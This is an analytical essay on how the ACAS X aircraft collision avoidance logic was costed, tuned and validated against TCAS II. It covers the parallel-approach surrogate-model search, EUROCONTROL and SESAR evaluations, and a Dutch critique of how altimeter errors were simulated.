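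None of these runs used the most likely state alone, so they don't show how much averaging over sensor errors helps. The distribution of τ also includes uncertainty about how the aircraft will move, which would remain even with perfect sensors.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also varied the bearing error from 0 to 15 degrees, running 500,000 simulations for each setting. In the radar-based encounters, the computed logic still had fewer NMACs and alerts than TCAS II. Bearing error affected it more in encounters between randomly accelerating aircraft, many of which were head-on. In those encounters, the standard 10-degree error and the other sensor errors together raised its NMACs from 1 to 29 per million, while those of TCAS II rose from 61 to 75. Large bearing errors led to wrong estimates of the intruder's heading, so the system sometimes gave no alert against a serious threat. TCAS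 II is less affected because it uses bearing only to suppress alerts when the projected miss distance is large.

These tests included only the kinds of error that the sensor model covers. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues that validation studies of collision avoidance systems have generally considered sensor errors only to a limited extent.

### Costs added in flight

After averaging the table costs, ACAS X adds what are called online costs, then picks the action with the lowest total cost. Some online costs depend on past events, such as when the last advisory ended, which the table's five variables do not record. Adding a ten-second timer to the table could multiply its size by ten.

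Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, lists the online costs in a development version in which an NMAC cost 0.65:

| Purpose | When the cost applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts at low altitude | Any advisory below about 1,000 ft; the strongest descents below about 1,500 ft | Infinite |
| Stable advisories | A change within 10 seconds of issuing an advisory | 0.05 for a reversal or withdrawal, 0.025 for other changes |
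| No rapid restarts | A new advisory within 10 seconds of the end of the last one | 0.05 |
| Time for tracking to settle | Any advisory in the first 3 seconds of a track | Infinite |
| Coordination | An advisory incompatible with the other aircraft's | Infinite |

ACAS X bans an advisory by giving it an infinite cost. The general low-altitude ban starts when a descending aircraft passes 900 ft and ends when a climbing aircraft passes 1,100 ft. This gap keeps alerts from switching on and off repeatedly around a single height.

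The finite costs can also change the outcome. If the probability of situation 1 in the two-situation example rises to 0.95, the average cost from the table is 0.039 for a climb and 0.0505 for no alert, so a climb is the better choice. But if another advisory ended five seconds ago, the restart cost raises the climb's average cost to 0.089, and the system issues no alert.

Two aircraft can receive conflicting advisories because each has its own sensors and its own belief state. Averaging cannot solve this problem, so aircraft coordinate their advisories. In one simulated encounter in the 2011 report, two aircraft used the computed logic without exchanging messages. Each aircraft's estimates placed it above the other, so both received advisories to descend. They passed within 15 ft vertically and 356 ft horizontally.

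To prevent this, ACAS X uses the same messages as TCAS II. An aircraft with a climb advisory tells the other not to climb. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to give way. Asmar describes an encounter in which climbing had the lowest penalty for both aircraft. One second later, the first aircraft's message gave every upward advisory an infinite penalty for the second, so descending became the second aircraft's lowest-penalty action.

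Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this rule in 500,000 encounters with perfect sensors. Without coordination, two aircraft with the computed logic had 7.0 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per million encounters. Requiring compatible advisories reduced this to 2.7, compared with 12 for two aircraft with TCAS II. They also computed a joint table for both aircraft, assuming that both would respond to advisories. Without messages between the aircraft, this more elaborate optimization alerted less often but was less safe than the simple hand-written rule, with 7.7 NMACs per million.

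The online costs are hand-set rules, and the low-altitude one is modeled on TCAS II. Dynamic programming computed the table without them, so the proof that no other policy can do better does not cover the complete system. For example, an aircraft at 1,150 ft that is descending at 1,500 ft/min will be below 900 ft in just over ten seconds. The table's cost for waiting assumes that the system can still alert after that, but the low-altitude rule will forbid it, so waiting is riskier than the stored cost implies. Asmar notes the same weakness in the coordination rule, because the stored costs assume that the other aircraft will not restrict later choices.

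## How were the costs tuned to reduce nuisance alerts?

The designers of ACAS X set the costs, computed the logic table, simulated it alongside TCAS II, looked for behaviour they disliked, then changed the costs and repeated the process. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds over fifteen months, which produced the version for a flight test planned for August 2013.

### One round of tuning

In each round, the team ran ACAS X and TCAS II through the same encounters and compared them on safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability. ACAS X had to do at least as well on every measure. Where it did not, the team described the behaviour it wanted, ranked these requests by importance and passed them to the engineers in charge of the costs. The engineers identified and adjusted the costs that affected each behaviour. If no existing cost could produce the change, they added a new one.

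Experts also examined individual encounters, especially those where the two systems acted very differently, and used plots of the logic to find out why. Pilots flew with different versions in a flight-deck simulator, which helped the team check whether the timing and length of the alerts suited a crew's other tasks.

All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS II, as measured by risk ratio, so the team could concentrate on which alerts the system gave and in what order.

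### What the first versions got wrong

The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS II but issued advisories to climb or descend more often, probably because of the cost function. If every first alert has the same cost, as in the 2011 report, a milder advisory such as "do not descend" will rarely have the lowest expected cost, because "climb" usually gives more separation.

The first version also issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. A crew would have heard rapid, contradictory instructions, but such a sequence can still have the lowest expected cost. At the 2011 cost of 0.01 per reversal, another reversal is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. That cost is the same however many reversals came before,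 so it doesn't account for a crew's growing confusion.

The team answered each fault with a change to the costs:

| Fault in early versions | Change | Ninth version compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| More disruptive climbs and descents | A higher cost for any alert, and a new cost that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | A higher cost for a reversal | 65% or 68% fewer |
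| Several reversals in one encounter | An infinite cost for any reversal after the first | At most one per encounter |
| 54% more crossings | Repeated adjustments to favour crossings only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |

Many of the early crossings had also led to reversals, because the logic later calculated that crossing was no longer the best choice. Reducing crossings therefore helped to reduce reversals.

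The infinite cost works as a fixed rule, similar to the one in TCAS II that allows a single reversal when the geometry changes. If an intruder manoeuvres again after ACAS X has reversed once, the system cannot reverse again, even if that would be safer. The team accepted that limit to rule out sequences of advisories that no crew could follow.

In one of the replayed encounters, the ownship was descending towards a climbing intruder that then levelled off. TCAS II issued an instruction to descend through the intruder's altitude, then one to climb, and finally one to level off. ACAS X alerted slightly later and issued only an instruction to level off, which the pilot was going to do anyway.

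### The ninth version against TCAS II

Holland and colleagues give some results twice, in the text and in a summary table, and the figures don't always agree. Except for the risk ratio, these are percentage changes in simulations of recorded TCAS II encounters:

| Measure | In the text | In the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% → 1.48% | 59% lower |
| All alerts | −50% | −59% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | −28% |
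| All alerts, 500 ft encounters | −67% | −67% |
| Disruptive alerts, 500 ft encounters | −58% | −58% |
| All alerts, 1,000 ft encounters | −55% | −71% |
| Disruptive alerts, 1,000 ft encounters | −76% | −55% |
| Reversals | −68% | −65% |
| Crossings | −53% | −53% |
| Strengthenings | +6% | +6% |

The paper's abstract also gives 59% for all alerts, and the breakdown by operator supports it. Alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. Any average of these three is at least 52%, so the total could be 50% only if other operators had smaller reductions. For 1,000 ft encounters, the 55% refers to all alerts in the text but to disruptive alerts in the table, so at least one label is probably wrong.

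The paper has another error that seems to be a misprint. It splits TCAS II's risk ratio into 1.62% from induced NMACs and 1.90% from unresolved ones, which add up to 3.52%, not the stated 3.60%. If the unresolved part were 1.98%, both the total and the stated 66% improvement would be right. None of these discrepancies changes the direction of a result.

Strengthenings increased because the team had heavily penalized strong first advisories. ACAS X tends to start with the mildest advisory that should be safe and to strengthen it if the aircraft keep converging. TCAS II often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later. In these simulations, TCAS II weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

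Alerts fell by 82% in high-altitude Class A airspace but by only 25% in Class D, around smaller airports with control towers. Disruptive alerts fell most in the procedures that the team had targeted. They fell by at least 55% in the 500 ft and 1,000 ft encounters but by only 28% overall, so in the remaining encounters they must have fallen by less than 28% or even increased.

### Earlier and later versions

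The year before, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported a 40% reduction in alerts after six rounds. The counts in their chart show what that figure includes:

| Type of encounter | TCAS II alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 ft vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
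| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| Total | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

The total fell by 34%. The counts give the published 40% only without parallel approaches, where ACAS X did worse. The article also gives the safety improvement as both 47% and 54%. Its risk ratios, 0.0896 for TCAS II and 0.0480 for ACAS X, imply a 46% reduction, and 54% is the share of TCAS II's risk that remained.

TCAS II's risk ratio was 9.0% in this article and 3.6% a year later. The two tests evidently used different encounters or assumptions, so systems can be meaningfully compared only within the same test.

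Castle's FAA slides, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014), give alert counts for several numbered versions of ACAS X. Run 9, the flight-test version, alerted in 98,546 encounters, 30% fewer than TCAS II's 140,265. This reduction is much smaller than the 50% or 59% in the 2013 paper, apparently for the same version. The slides' count includes parallel approaches, all military aircraft and formation flights, which may account for much of the gap.

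Run 11, the first version tuned to allow for biased altimeters, alerted in 85% as many encounters as TCAS II. Some of the earlier reduction may have depended on treating altimeters as more accurate than they are, although Run 11 may have differed in other ways too. Run 12 lowered this to 67% with existing sensors and 61% with ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions.

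Later figures appear in Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, who took them from an FAA presentation on version 0.10.3 of ACAS Xa. Alerts were down 52%, from 252,656 to 121,267. The main comparisons are:

| Measure | Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Holland and colleagues, 2013 | Lee and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC risk | −46% | −59% | −17% to −54% |
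| All alerts | −34% or −40% | −50% or −59% | −52% |
| Corrective or disruptive alerts at 500 ft | not given | −58% | −33% |
| Reversals | not given | −65% or −68% | −46% |
| Crossings | not given | −53% | −50.5% |

Later versions kept the reduction in alerts but did not increase the safety margin. The 54% in the last column comes from a set of 100,000 unusually dangerous encounters. On nearly six million encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's American model, version 0.10.3 reduced NMAC risk by about 20%. The 2013 figure of 59% also came from the laboratory's American model, although the tests may have used different assumptions about sensors and pilots. The 500 ft figures are not fully comparable either, since the later one covers only level aircraft exactly 500 ft apart.

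All the alert figures in this table come from encounters in which TCAS II had alerted, so they cannot include new alerts in other traffic.

### Why parallel runways needed a separate mode

ACAS X did worse than TCAS II on parallel approaches because the designers had left them out of the model used to compute the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the designers did so because aircraft on these approaches fly close together with little risk unless someone makes a mistake. An aircraft on the neighbouring approach may look much like one that could turn across the ownship's path. Changing the standard logic to suppress alerts for such an aircraft could also suppress alerts for a real threat elsewhere.

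Alerts during parallel approaches were a serious problem at some airports. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that these approaches accounted for 13% of resolution advisories in busy American regions between October 2010 and March 2011. The share was 93% around San Francisco and more than half around Atlanta and Denver. Pilots often responded by switching TCAS II to a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

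ACAS Xo solved this problem by applying separately tuned logic to one selected aircraft on the neighbouring approach and the standard logic to all the others. Smith tuned a version for runways 3,000 ft apart.

The test set contained 100,000 encounters built from about 140,000 recorded approaches in poor visibility. Smith made large deviations up to 1,000 times more likely than small ones and included blunders such as lining up with the wrong runway or turning towards the other aircraft. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC.

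Smith combined two results into a single score, which the tuning had to make as low as possible:

score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate

Here, the unnecessary alert rate, which Smith calls the nuisance alert rate, is the share of encounters without an NMAC in which the system alerted.

### Searching with a surrogate model

Scoring one group of settings requires computing a table and simulating thousands of encounters. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five settings would require 100,000 tables. Castle's figures for the main system imply about 25 minutes per table, so computing them all would take almost five years on one machine.

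A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings without running the simulation. It fills in the space between the settings already tested, and each new simulation makes it more accurate. Smith's search had four stages:

1. Choose eight of the logic's 46 settings that seemed relevant, vary them and keep the five with the largest effects.
2. Simulate 40 combinations of those five, spread evenly over the range of possible values.
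3. Fit the surrogate model and use it to choose the most promising combination to simulate next.
4. Add the new result, refit the model and repeat, 80 times in all.

The surrogate was a Kriging model, a method first developed to predict mineral concentrations between drilling sites. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For two combinations *x* and *x*′, the assumed correlation between their scores is

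exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ |*xⱼ* − *x*′ⱼ|ᵖ)

where *j* runs over the five settings. A large θⱼ means that even a small change in setting *j* can alter the score considerably, and *p*, which can differ between settings, controls how smoothly the score varies. The computer estimates both from the results so far. For any untested combination, the model then gives a predicted score *ŷ* and a standard deviation *ŝ*, which is larger far from the combinations already tested.

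Always testing the lowest predicted score could leave the search stuck in one region. Smith therefore used the expected improvement over the best score so far, *y*\*:

EI = (*y*\* − *ŷ*) Φ(*z*) + *ŝ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*y*\* − *ŷ*) / *ŝ*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 0.0080. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.0078 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, which gives an expected improvement of 0.0002. Another has a worse predicted score, 0.0085, but a larger standard deviation, 0.0020. Its expected improvement is almost 0.0006, so the search tests it next.

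The best result came from the 103rd of the 120 combinations, with a risk ratio of 0.0014 and an unnecessary alert rate of 12.9%. Smith then put each setting back to its value in the standard logic while leaving the other four unchanged. The standard values below follow from the percentage changes that Smith reports:

| Setting | Standard logic | Parallel mode | Unnecessary alert rate if put back | NMACs if put back |
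|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an alert | 0.0025 | 0.0038 | 20.5% | 2 |
| Seconds that alerts may continue once the aircraft are horizontally in conflict | 3 | 5 | 10.7% | 10 |
| Horizontal distance that the logic treats as an NMAC | 1,000 ft | 278 ft | 51.6% | 0 |
| Vertical distance that the logic treats as an NMAC | 100 ft | 90 ft | 24.1% | 2 |
| Distance below which the logic uses vertical as well as horizontal data to estimate the time to conflict | 3,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 70.9% | 0 |

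Changing how the logic defined an NMAC and how it handled slowly converging aircraft prevented far more unnecessary alerts than changing the cost of an alert. The logic's definition then no longer matched the real one of 500 ft and 100 ft, which Smith still used to count the results. A tuned setting is therefore chosen for the behaviour it produces, even if it describes the world less accurately.

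The vertical distance seems to affect the results only when it crosses a threshold. In several trials, values from 28 to 91 ft gave identical results when the other settings were the same, but raising the distance from 90 to 100 ft nearly doubled the unnecessary alerts. The table's altitude grid is a likely reason. If its points are 100 ft apart, as in the 2011 model, any value below 100 ft includes only the point at the intruder's own altitude.

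### How well the parallel mode worked

Smith compared the tuned mode with TCAS II on the encounters used for tuning and on two newly generated sets. In each pair of figures, the parallel mode comes first:

| Encounters | NMACs without a system | NMACs with the system | Unnecessary alert rate | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | 1,429 | 2 / 7 | 12.9% / 35.8% | 236 / 2,283 |
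| New, with blunders | 877 | 1 / 2 | 2.2% / 13.3% | 27 / 224 |
| New, without added blunders | 156 | 3 / 17 | 4.2% / 18.1% | 38 / 925 |

The results on the new sets matter most because the search had not used those sets. The reduction in unnecessary alerts was at least as large on them as on the original set. The small NMAC counts in the first two rows are less informative. The two NMACs that remained with the parallel mode in the first row, and all three in the second row, occurred at low altitudes where both systems suppress alerts.

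Smith also simulated approaches with no blunders, varying the aircraft's relative speed and position and how accurately they followed their paths. With realistic navigation errors, TCAS II alerted in 30% or more of the encounters in its worst configurations. The parallel mode's alert rate reached about 6% with the least accurate navigation and was about 3% or less otherwise.

The mode could still alert too late. In the hardest geometry Smith found for an intruder turning at the standard rate of 3 degrees per second, the logic alerted ten seconds after the turn began, but it needed to alert within nine. The aircraft were only 63 ft apart vertically when they came within 500 ft horizontally. Smith did not run TCAS II on these worst cases, so they don't show which system would have done better.

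The settings may also be unsuitable for closer runways, some of which are only 700 ft apart. For aircraft at the same altitude, the tuned mode alerted at distances up to 2,125 ft, compared with 1,375 ft for TCAS II. Two aircraft flying safely side by side 2,000 ft apart could trigger an alert from the tuned mode but not from TCAS II. Using a separate mode for each type of operation reduces conflicts between goals, but each mode must be tuned and tested.

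### How much is one NMAC worth?

The surrogate model finds good settings for a given score, but someone has to choose the weights in that score. Smith repeated the search with six different weightings and checked the preferred one against Smith's own manual ranking of the results.

With 1,429 NMACs and 98,571 other encounters, the 95/5 weighting makes one NMAC count as much as about 1,300 unnecessary alerts. Raising the risk ratio's weight to 97.5% led to settings with one fewer NMAC but about 4,000 more unnecessary alerts, a rate of 17.0%, which Smith judged too high. Lowering the weight to 85% led to a rate of 11.6% but two more NMACs, which Smith also rejected.

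These comparisons rest on very small differences in safety. In two of the searches, the same printed settings left one NMAC in one run and three in the other. The 97.5% search also missed the settings that Smith finally chose, which score better under the 97.5% weighting than the settings it found (0.0046 against 0.0049). The results for each weighting therefore depend on chance in the search as well as on the designer's priorities.

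Preference elicitation infers the weights from an expert's choices between pairs of results, so the expert doesn't have to name a weight. Smith's judgments can illustrate the method. Smith preferred the chosen settings to those with one fewer NMAC and 4,000 more alerts, which implies that the risk ratio's weight is below about 98.3%. Smith also preferred them to the settings with two more NMACs and fewer alerts, which implies that the weight is above about 90.3%. This range still allows one NMAC to equal anything from about 640 to 4,000 unnecessary alerts, but further questions could narrow it.

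*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) reports that the developers of ACAS X used this kind of learning to balance competing objectives. Such methods choose each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. Bayesian versions keep a probability distribution over the weights, so one inconsistent answer does not necessarily rule out the right value. The MIT thesis *Multi-objective optimization of next-generation aircraft collision avoidance software* developed an elicitation algorithm for tuning ACAS X on more than one measure.

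By 2014 the main programme had combined automated search with expert preferences. Castle gives the time for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Compute a logic table | 5 minutes |
| Simulate it | 20 minutes |
| Use the surrogate model to choose the next settings | 5 seconds |
| Review the best versions and update the score with the analysts' preferences | Weekly |

Each trial took about 25 minutes, so a computer running continuously could test some 400 versions between weekly reviews. It varied settings that included the costs of reversals, strengthenings and changes in vertical rate, and the amount of random aircraft acceleration in the model. The analysts no longer had to guess which cost would correct a fault, but they still had to recognize the fault and say how much it mattered.

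### Who decided the trade-offs?

A team of experts from several organizations made these decisions. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the experts studied the requirements behind TCAS II and gave the engineers either target rates or general recommendations, such as fewer reversals. Pilots had influenced some priorities much earlier by singling out reversals and crossings as a concern when TCAS was first developed. Holland and colleagues do not explain how the team settled disagreements about the ranking.

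The priorities also reflected American traffic. The team worked hard to reduce alerts during visual separation at 500 ft, which is rare outside the United States. Europe had a stronger interest in the 1,000 ft level-offs.

Requiring ACAS X to match or beat TCAS II on every measure, rather than on a single weighted score, made some of these decisions easier. Someone who cares mainly about collisions and someone who cares mainly about disruption can both accept a version that improves both, even if they disagree about how many alerts are as bad as one NMAC.

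But the standard for each measure was whatever TCAS II happened to achieve. A version with far fewer near mid-air collisions would fail if it had slightly more reversals, while one that was barely better on every measure would pass. Each added measure can also rule out versions that might have been better overall.

The team made exceptions to the rule. It accepted 6% more strengthenings in exchange for milder first advisories, and it moved parallel approaches into a separate mode instead of delaying the standard logic until it could match TCAS II on them. The rule also didn't determine how to use any improvement beyond TCAS II. With 59% less risk than TCAS II, the designers might have accepted somewhat more risk in return for even fewer alerts, so they still had to judge what mattered most.

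The rule also could not protect a benefit that none of the metrics included. When two level aircraft approach head-on 500 ft apart vertically, TCAS II always issues a preventive advisory and the ninth version of ACAS X issues none. The team counted this as an improvement, although it removes the advance guidance that Olszta and Olson had valued. The risk ratio reflects that loss only to the extent that the simulated encounters contain sudden climbs or descents.

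## Did the simulated gains hold up in independent studies, flight tests and service?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulations run by the designers of ACAS X, and most of their alert counts cover only encounters in which TCAS II had alerted. Since then, crews have flown the system in the United States, European organisations have simulated it on European traffic, and a Dutch researcher has examined how both groups estimated the risk of an NMAC. The reduction in alerts held up well. The safety gain is smaller than the 59% figure from 2013, and its size is disputed.

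### What the flight tests could show

The ACAS Xa team flew two developmental campaigns with a total of 279 scripted encounters, according to Katz and colleagues. The crews followed planned paths that kept the aircraft safely apart, so the flights do not directly measure how many collisions the system prevents. The team used the data mainly to correct and validate its modelling tools, but also collected pilots' comments on the alerts and found several performance problems to fix.

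In a later operational evaluation, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months to test whether its alerts were acceptable in everyday flying. The encounters were unscripted. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the software that tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues mention no change to the costs behind the RAs, which is mildly encouraging for the tuning. But they don't give an alert rate from these flights, so the evaluation can't confirm the percentage reductions from the simulations.

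Mid-air collisions are too rare for the accident record to settle the safety question either. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. Jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that means one collision every eight or nine years worldwide. If ACAS X cut the rate by 20%, the average gap would grow to about eleven years, and it would take many decades to detect the change. Alerts are far more common, so monitoring could show a change in the alert rate much sooner, but the claim of greater safety has to rest mainly on simulation.

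### Simulating ACAS Xa on European traffic

European and American traffic differ enough that each needs its own encounter model. In 2019, the *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework* from SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, summarised the results of 17 computer simulations and one real-time simulation with pilots. SESAR ran no flight trials in Europe, though one of its partners helped to set up and analyse an American one.

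The main results are for Run 15.4, the version in the standard published in October 2018. If every aircraft carried it, safety in European airspace would improve by 16%. Alerts fell by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levelled off 1,000 ft from another, which are the main source of unwanted alerts in Europe. In the real-time simulation, airline and test pilots received 12 RAs on a flight from Paris to London and back. They found the alerts satisfactory except in one situation, where they thought the RA came too late.

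EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, then tested a revised version of ACAS Xa. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) is based on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. EUROCONTROL fitted a statistical model to the data and generated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety simulations covered some 140 million combinations of encounters and equipment and took about three months.

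| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II version 7.1 |
|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow their RAs | 16% to 24% better |
| Safety when one pilot does not follow the RA | About 47% better |
| Number of RAs | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an RA | 85%, against 97% |
| RAs without a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before, intruder unequipped | 104 encounters, against 71 |

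The first row gives a range because ACAS Xa tracks intruders better when they broadcast their positions by ADS-B. The second row covers encounters like the Überlingen collision, where one crew flew against its RA. ACAS Xa has its largest safety advantage in these encounters.

EUROCONTROL's alert count is stronger evidence than the American one because it does not depend on TCAS II having alerted. EUROCONTROL began with about 1.6 million close encounters found in ordinary radar data, filtered them, and assessed those in which either system alerted in simulation. The count therefore included any alerts that ACAS Xa produced where TCAS II did not. The total still fell by about 60%, compared with 52% on American recordings. Selecting encounters in which TCAS II had alerted therefore does not explain most of the American reduction.

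EUROCONTROL also removed the effect of recorded RAs before fitting its encounter model, but the radar encounters it replayed directly may still include some pilots' responses to TCAS II.

The safety gain was also similar in the later American results, where version 0.10.3 reduced NMAC risk by about 20% on the American encounter model. The two groups tested different versions on different traffic, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign that tuning on American traffic made the system much less effective in Europe.

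It is less clear how much of the reduction in alerts comes from dynamic programming. A footnote in EUROCONTROL's report mentions a European proposal to adjust TCAS II's alert thresholds, which could cut alerts by up to 40%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 60% reduction without testing both systems on the same encounters and knowing how safe each is. But it suggests that retuning the old rules could have achieved a good part of the reduction.

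### Where European priorities differed

SESAR also sent the FAA a list of concerns about Run 15.4. Several of them are about behaviour that the American team had chosen deliberately or accepted as a fair price:

| Behaviour of ACAS Xa | View of the American team | European concern |
|---|---|---|
| No preventive RA when level aircraft pass 500 ft apart | Fewer unnecessary alerts | Pilots lose a useful warning |
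| RAs rarely weaken after the first one | The first RA is milder | Aircraft stray further from their altitude and might meet a third aircraft |
| More RAs that tell the pilot to climb or descend faster | Acceptable in return for milder first RAs | The benefit depends more on crews complying faithfully |

The two groups disagree about what should count against a setting, so more accurate simulation would not resolve the disagreement. They could accept all of each other's test results and still prefer different settings.

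Other concerns were about behaviour that neither side wanted. Run 15.4 could reverse an RA three times in one encounter. The ninth version had allowed only one reversal, so the designers had evidently relaxed that limit. SESAR warned that pilots would find such sequences stressful and might not comply. It also found more crossings than with TCAS II, whereas the American tests had found about half as many as with TCAS II. Such results can depend on the traffic or the version, even when the overall alert rate improves in both places.

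SESAR's concern about compliance is hard to reconcile with EUROCONTROL's later finding that ACAS Xa has its largest advantage when one pilot does not comply. However, the two organizations examined different versions of the system and different questions. The other aircraft's system can work around a pilot who ignores every RA, because that pilot flies a fairly predictable path, but it is harder to work around one who complies late or with only some of the instructions.

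EUROCONTROL used acceptance criteria that SESAR researchers had written in 2015, while ACAS Xa was still in development. The criteria set a minimum improvement of 5% and a target of 25% for both safety and the number of alerts. ACAS Xa easily passed the target for alerts. For safety, it met the minimum but fell just short of the target.

ACAS Xa did less well on very close encounters, which in en-route airspace are those where the aircraft would come within one nautical mile horizontally and 600 ft vertically. The criteria included an absolute requirement for a corrective RA in nearly all of these encounters, with 95% as a guide, because pilots would want one. With ACAS Xa, only 85% triggered any RA.

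EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended accepting ACAS Xa. It treated the criteria as guidance and explained that the missing alerts occurred only when aircraft were converging very slowly. Its safety simulations showed no harm from the missing alerts, which it considered closely linked to the lower alert rate. This is reasonable, but it means EUROCONTROL used a low estimated collision risk to justify relaxing a rule about what pilots would expect. It recommended telling crews in training that some very close encounters will produce no RA.

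EUROCONTROL looked for any measure on which ACAS Xa was clearly worse than TCAS II, and asked whether it was at least as good on average and free of serious weaknesses. This test was more flexible than the American aim of matching TCAS II on every measure. For example, TCAS II was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL accepted this because the difference was about a tenth of the overall benefit, and ACAS Xa did better when one pilot ignored the RA.

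SESAR's tests found that the tracking software estimated intruders' positions more accurately than the raw sensor data did, but gave too narrow a range of possible positions. SESAR concluded that this did not affect the system as a whole, because the designers had tuned the alerting logic with these trackers. The two parts are therefore less independent than they look, and the alerting logic might need retuning if a manufacturer corrected the trackers' uncertainty estimates.

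### The Dutch criticism

SESAR, EUROCONTROL and the American team relied on similar assumptions about altimeters and pilots. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that these assumptions can make the estimated NMAC risk too low, and that the error is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Stroeve works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which helped build the simulator that EUROCONTROL used, so the dispute is mostly about how to use the simulator.

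The usual method, also used in the 2010 tests, adds altimeter errors to the final vertical separation only after simulating the encounter. It therefore leaves out how a wrong altitude affects which RA the system gives in a real encounter. In Stroeve's study, the altimeter error for a typical pair of aircraft has a standard deviation of 76 ft.

In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot follows the RAs. Without sensor errors, that pilot first receives an RA to keep descending, then a reversal to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. Adding an error of 76 ft, or even several times that, to this separation would never produce an NMAC. But when the simulation includes sensor errors from the start, the system sometimes issues an RA to descend faster instead of reversing, and an NMAC follows.

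To measure the effect, Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters between two aircraft at about 12,000 ft, both with the same system. All of them would have come within NMAC range without it. Stroeve then estimated the NMAC probability in two ways, by adding altimeter errors afterwards and by including them throughout repeated simulations. The table gives the increase when the errors are included throughout:

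| Movement of the aircraft | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes in vertical rate | 5.8% | 10% |

These percentages compare two estimates for the same system, so they do not mean that ACAS Xa is less safe than TCAS II. A large percentage of a small risk can also still be small. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa had considerably fewer NMACs than TCAS II in the sets with turns or changes in vertical rate.

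A rough calculation shows how much the correction could change the European result. If the usual method finds ACAS Xa 20% safer, but the true risks are higher by the percentages in the third row, the advantage shrinks to about 11%. With the fourth row it shrinks to about 17%. The figures for turns alone would make ACAS Xa about 23% less safe, but its advantage in those encounters is much larger than 20% before the correction.

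Even this calculation relies too heavily on the percentages, because Stroeve's encounters are not a representative sample of traffic and all take place in the altitude band where EUROCONTROL found that TCAS II did better between two equipped aircraft. The safety gain is probably real but somewhat smaller than the European estimate. A firm figure would require running EUROCONTROL's representative encounters with altimeter errors included throughout.

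Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive because its designers tuned it too closely to simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards. A search over costs keeps whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulation leaves something out. Engineers can bias hand-written rules in the same way, but Stroeve thinks that being able to interpret the rules helps them avoid extreme settings.

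This explanation is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to retune the costs with altimeter errors included throughout and see whether the extra sensitivity disappeared. From Run 11 onwards, the designers tuned the system to allow for biased altimeters, so they did not overlook the problem altogether. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, do not respond to the criticism.

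Stroeve argues more broadly that the tests used to approve a system should differ from those used to tune it. European approval only partly met this condition. EUROCONTROL had its own radar data and encounter model, although it adapted the model from Lincoln Laboratory's. It ran simulations with and without noise in the surveillance data, but it still added altimeter errors afterwards, and the simulated pilots either responded in the standard way or not at all.

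The choice of pilot model may matter most. In Stroeve's simulations, differences in how pilots responded generally affected the NMAC risk more than sensor errors did, and much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 ft apart when one did not respond. When that pilot responded slowly, an NMAC occurred. The system had issued the slow pilot a level-off advisory, then reversed it to a descent just as the pilot began to respond, while the other aircraft had reversed to a climb. A test with only perfect and unresponsive pilots would miss this case.

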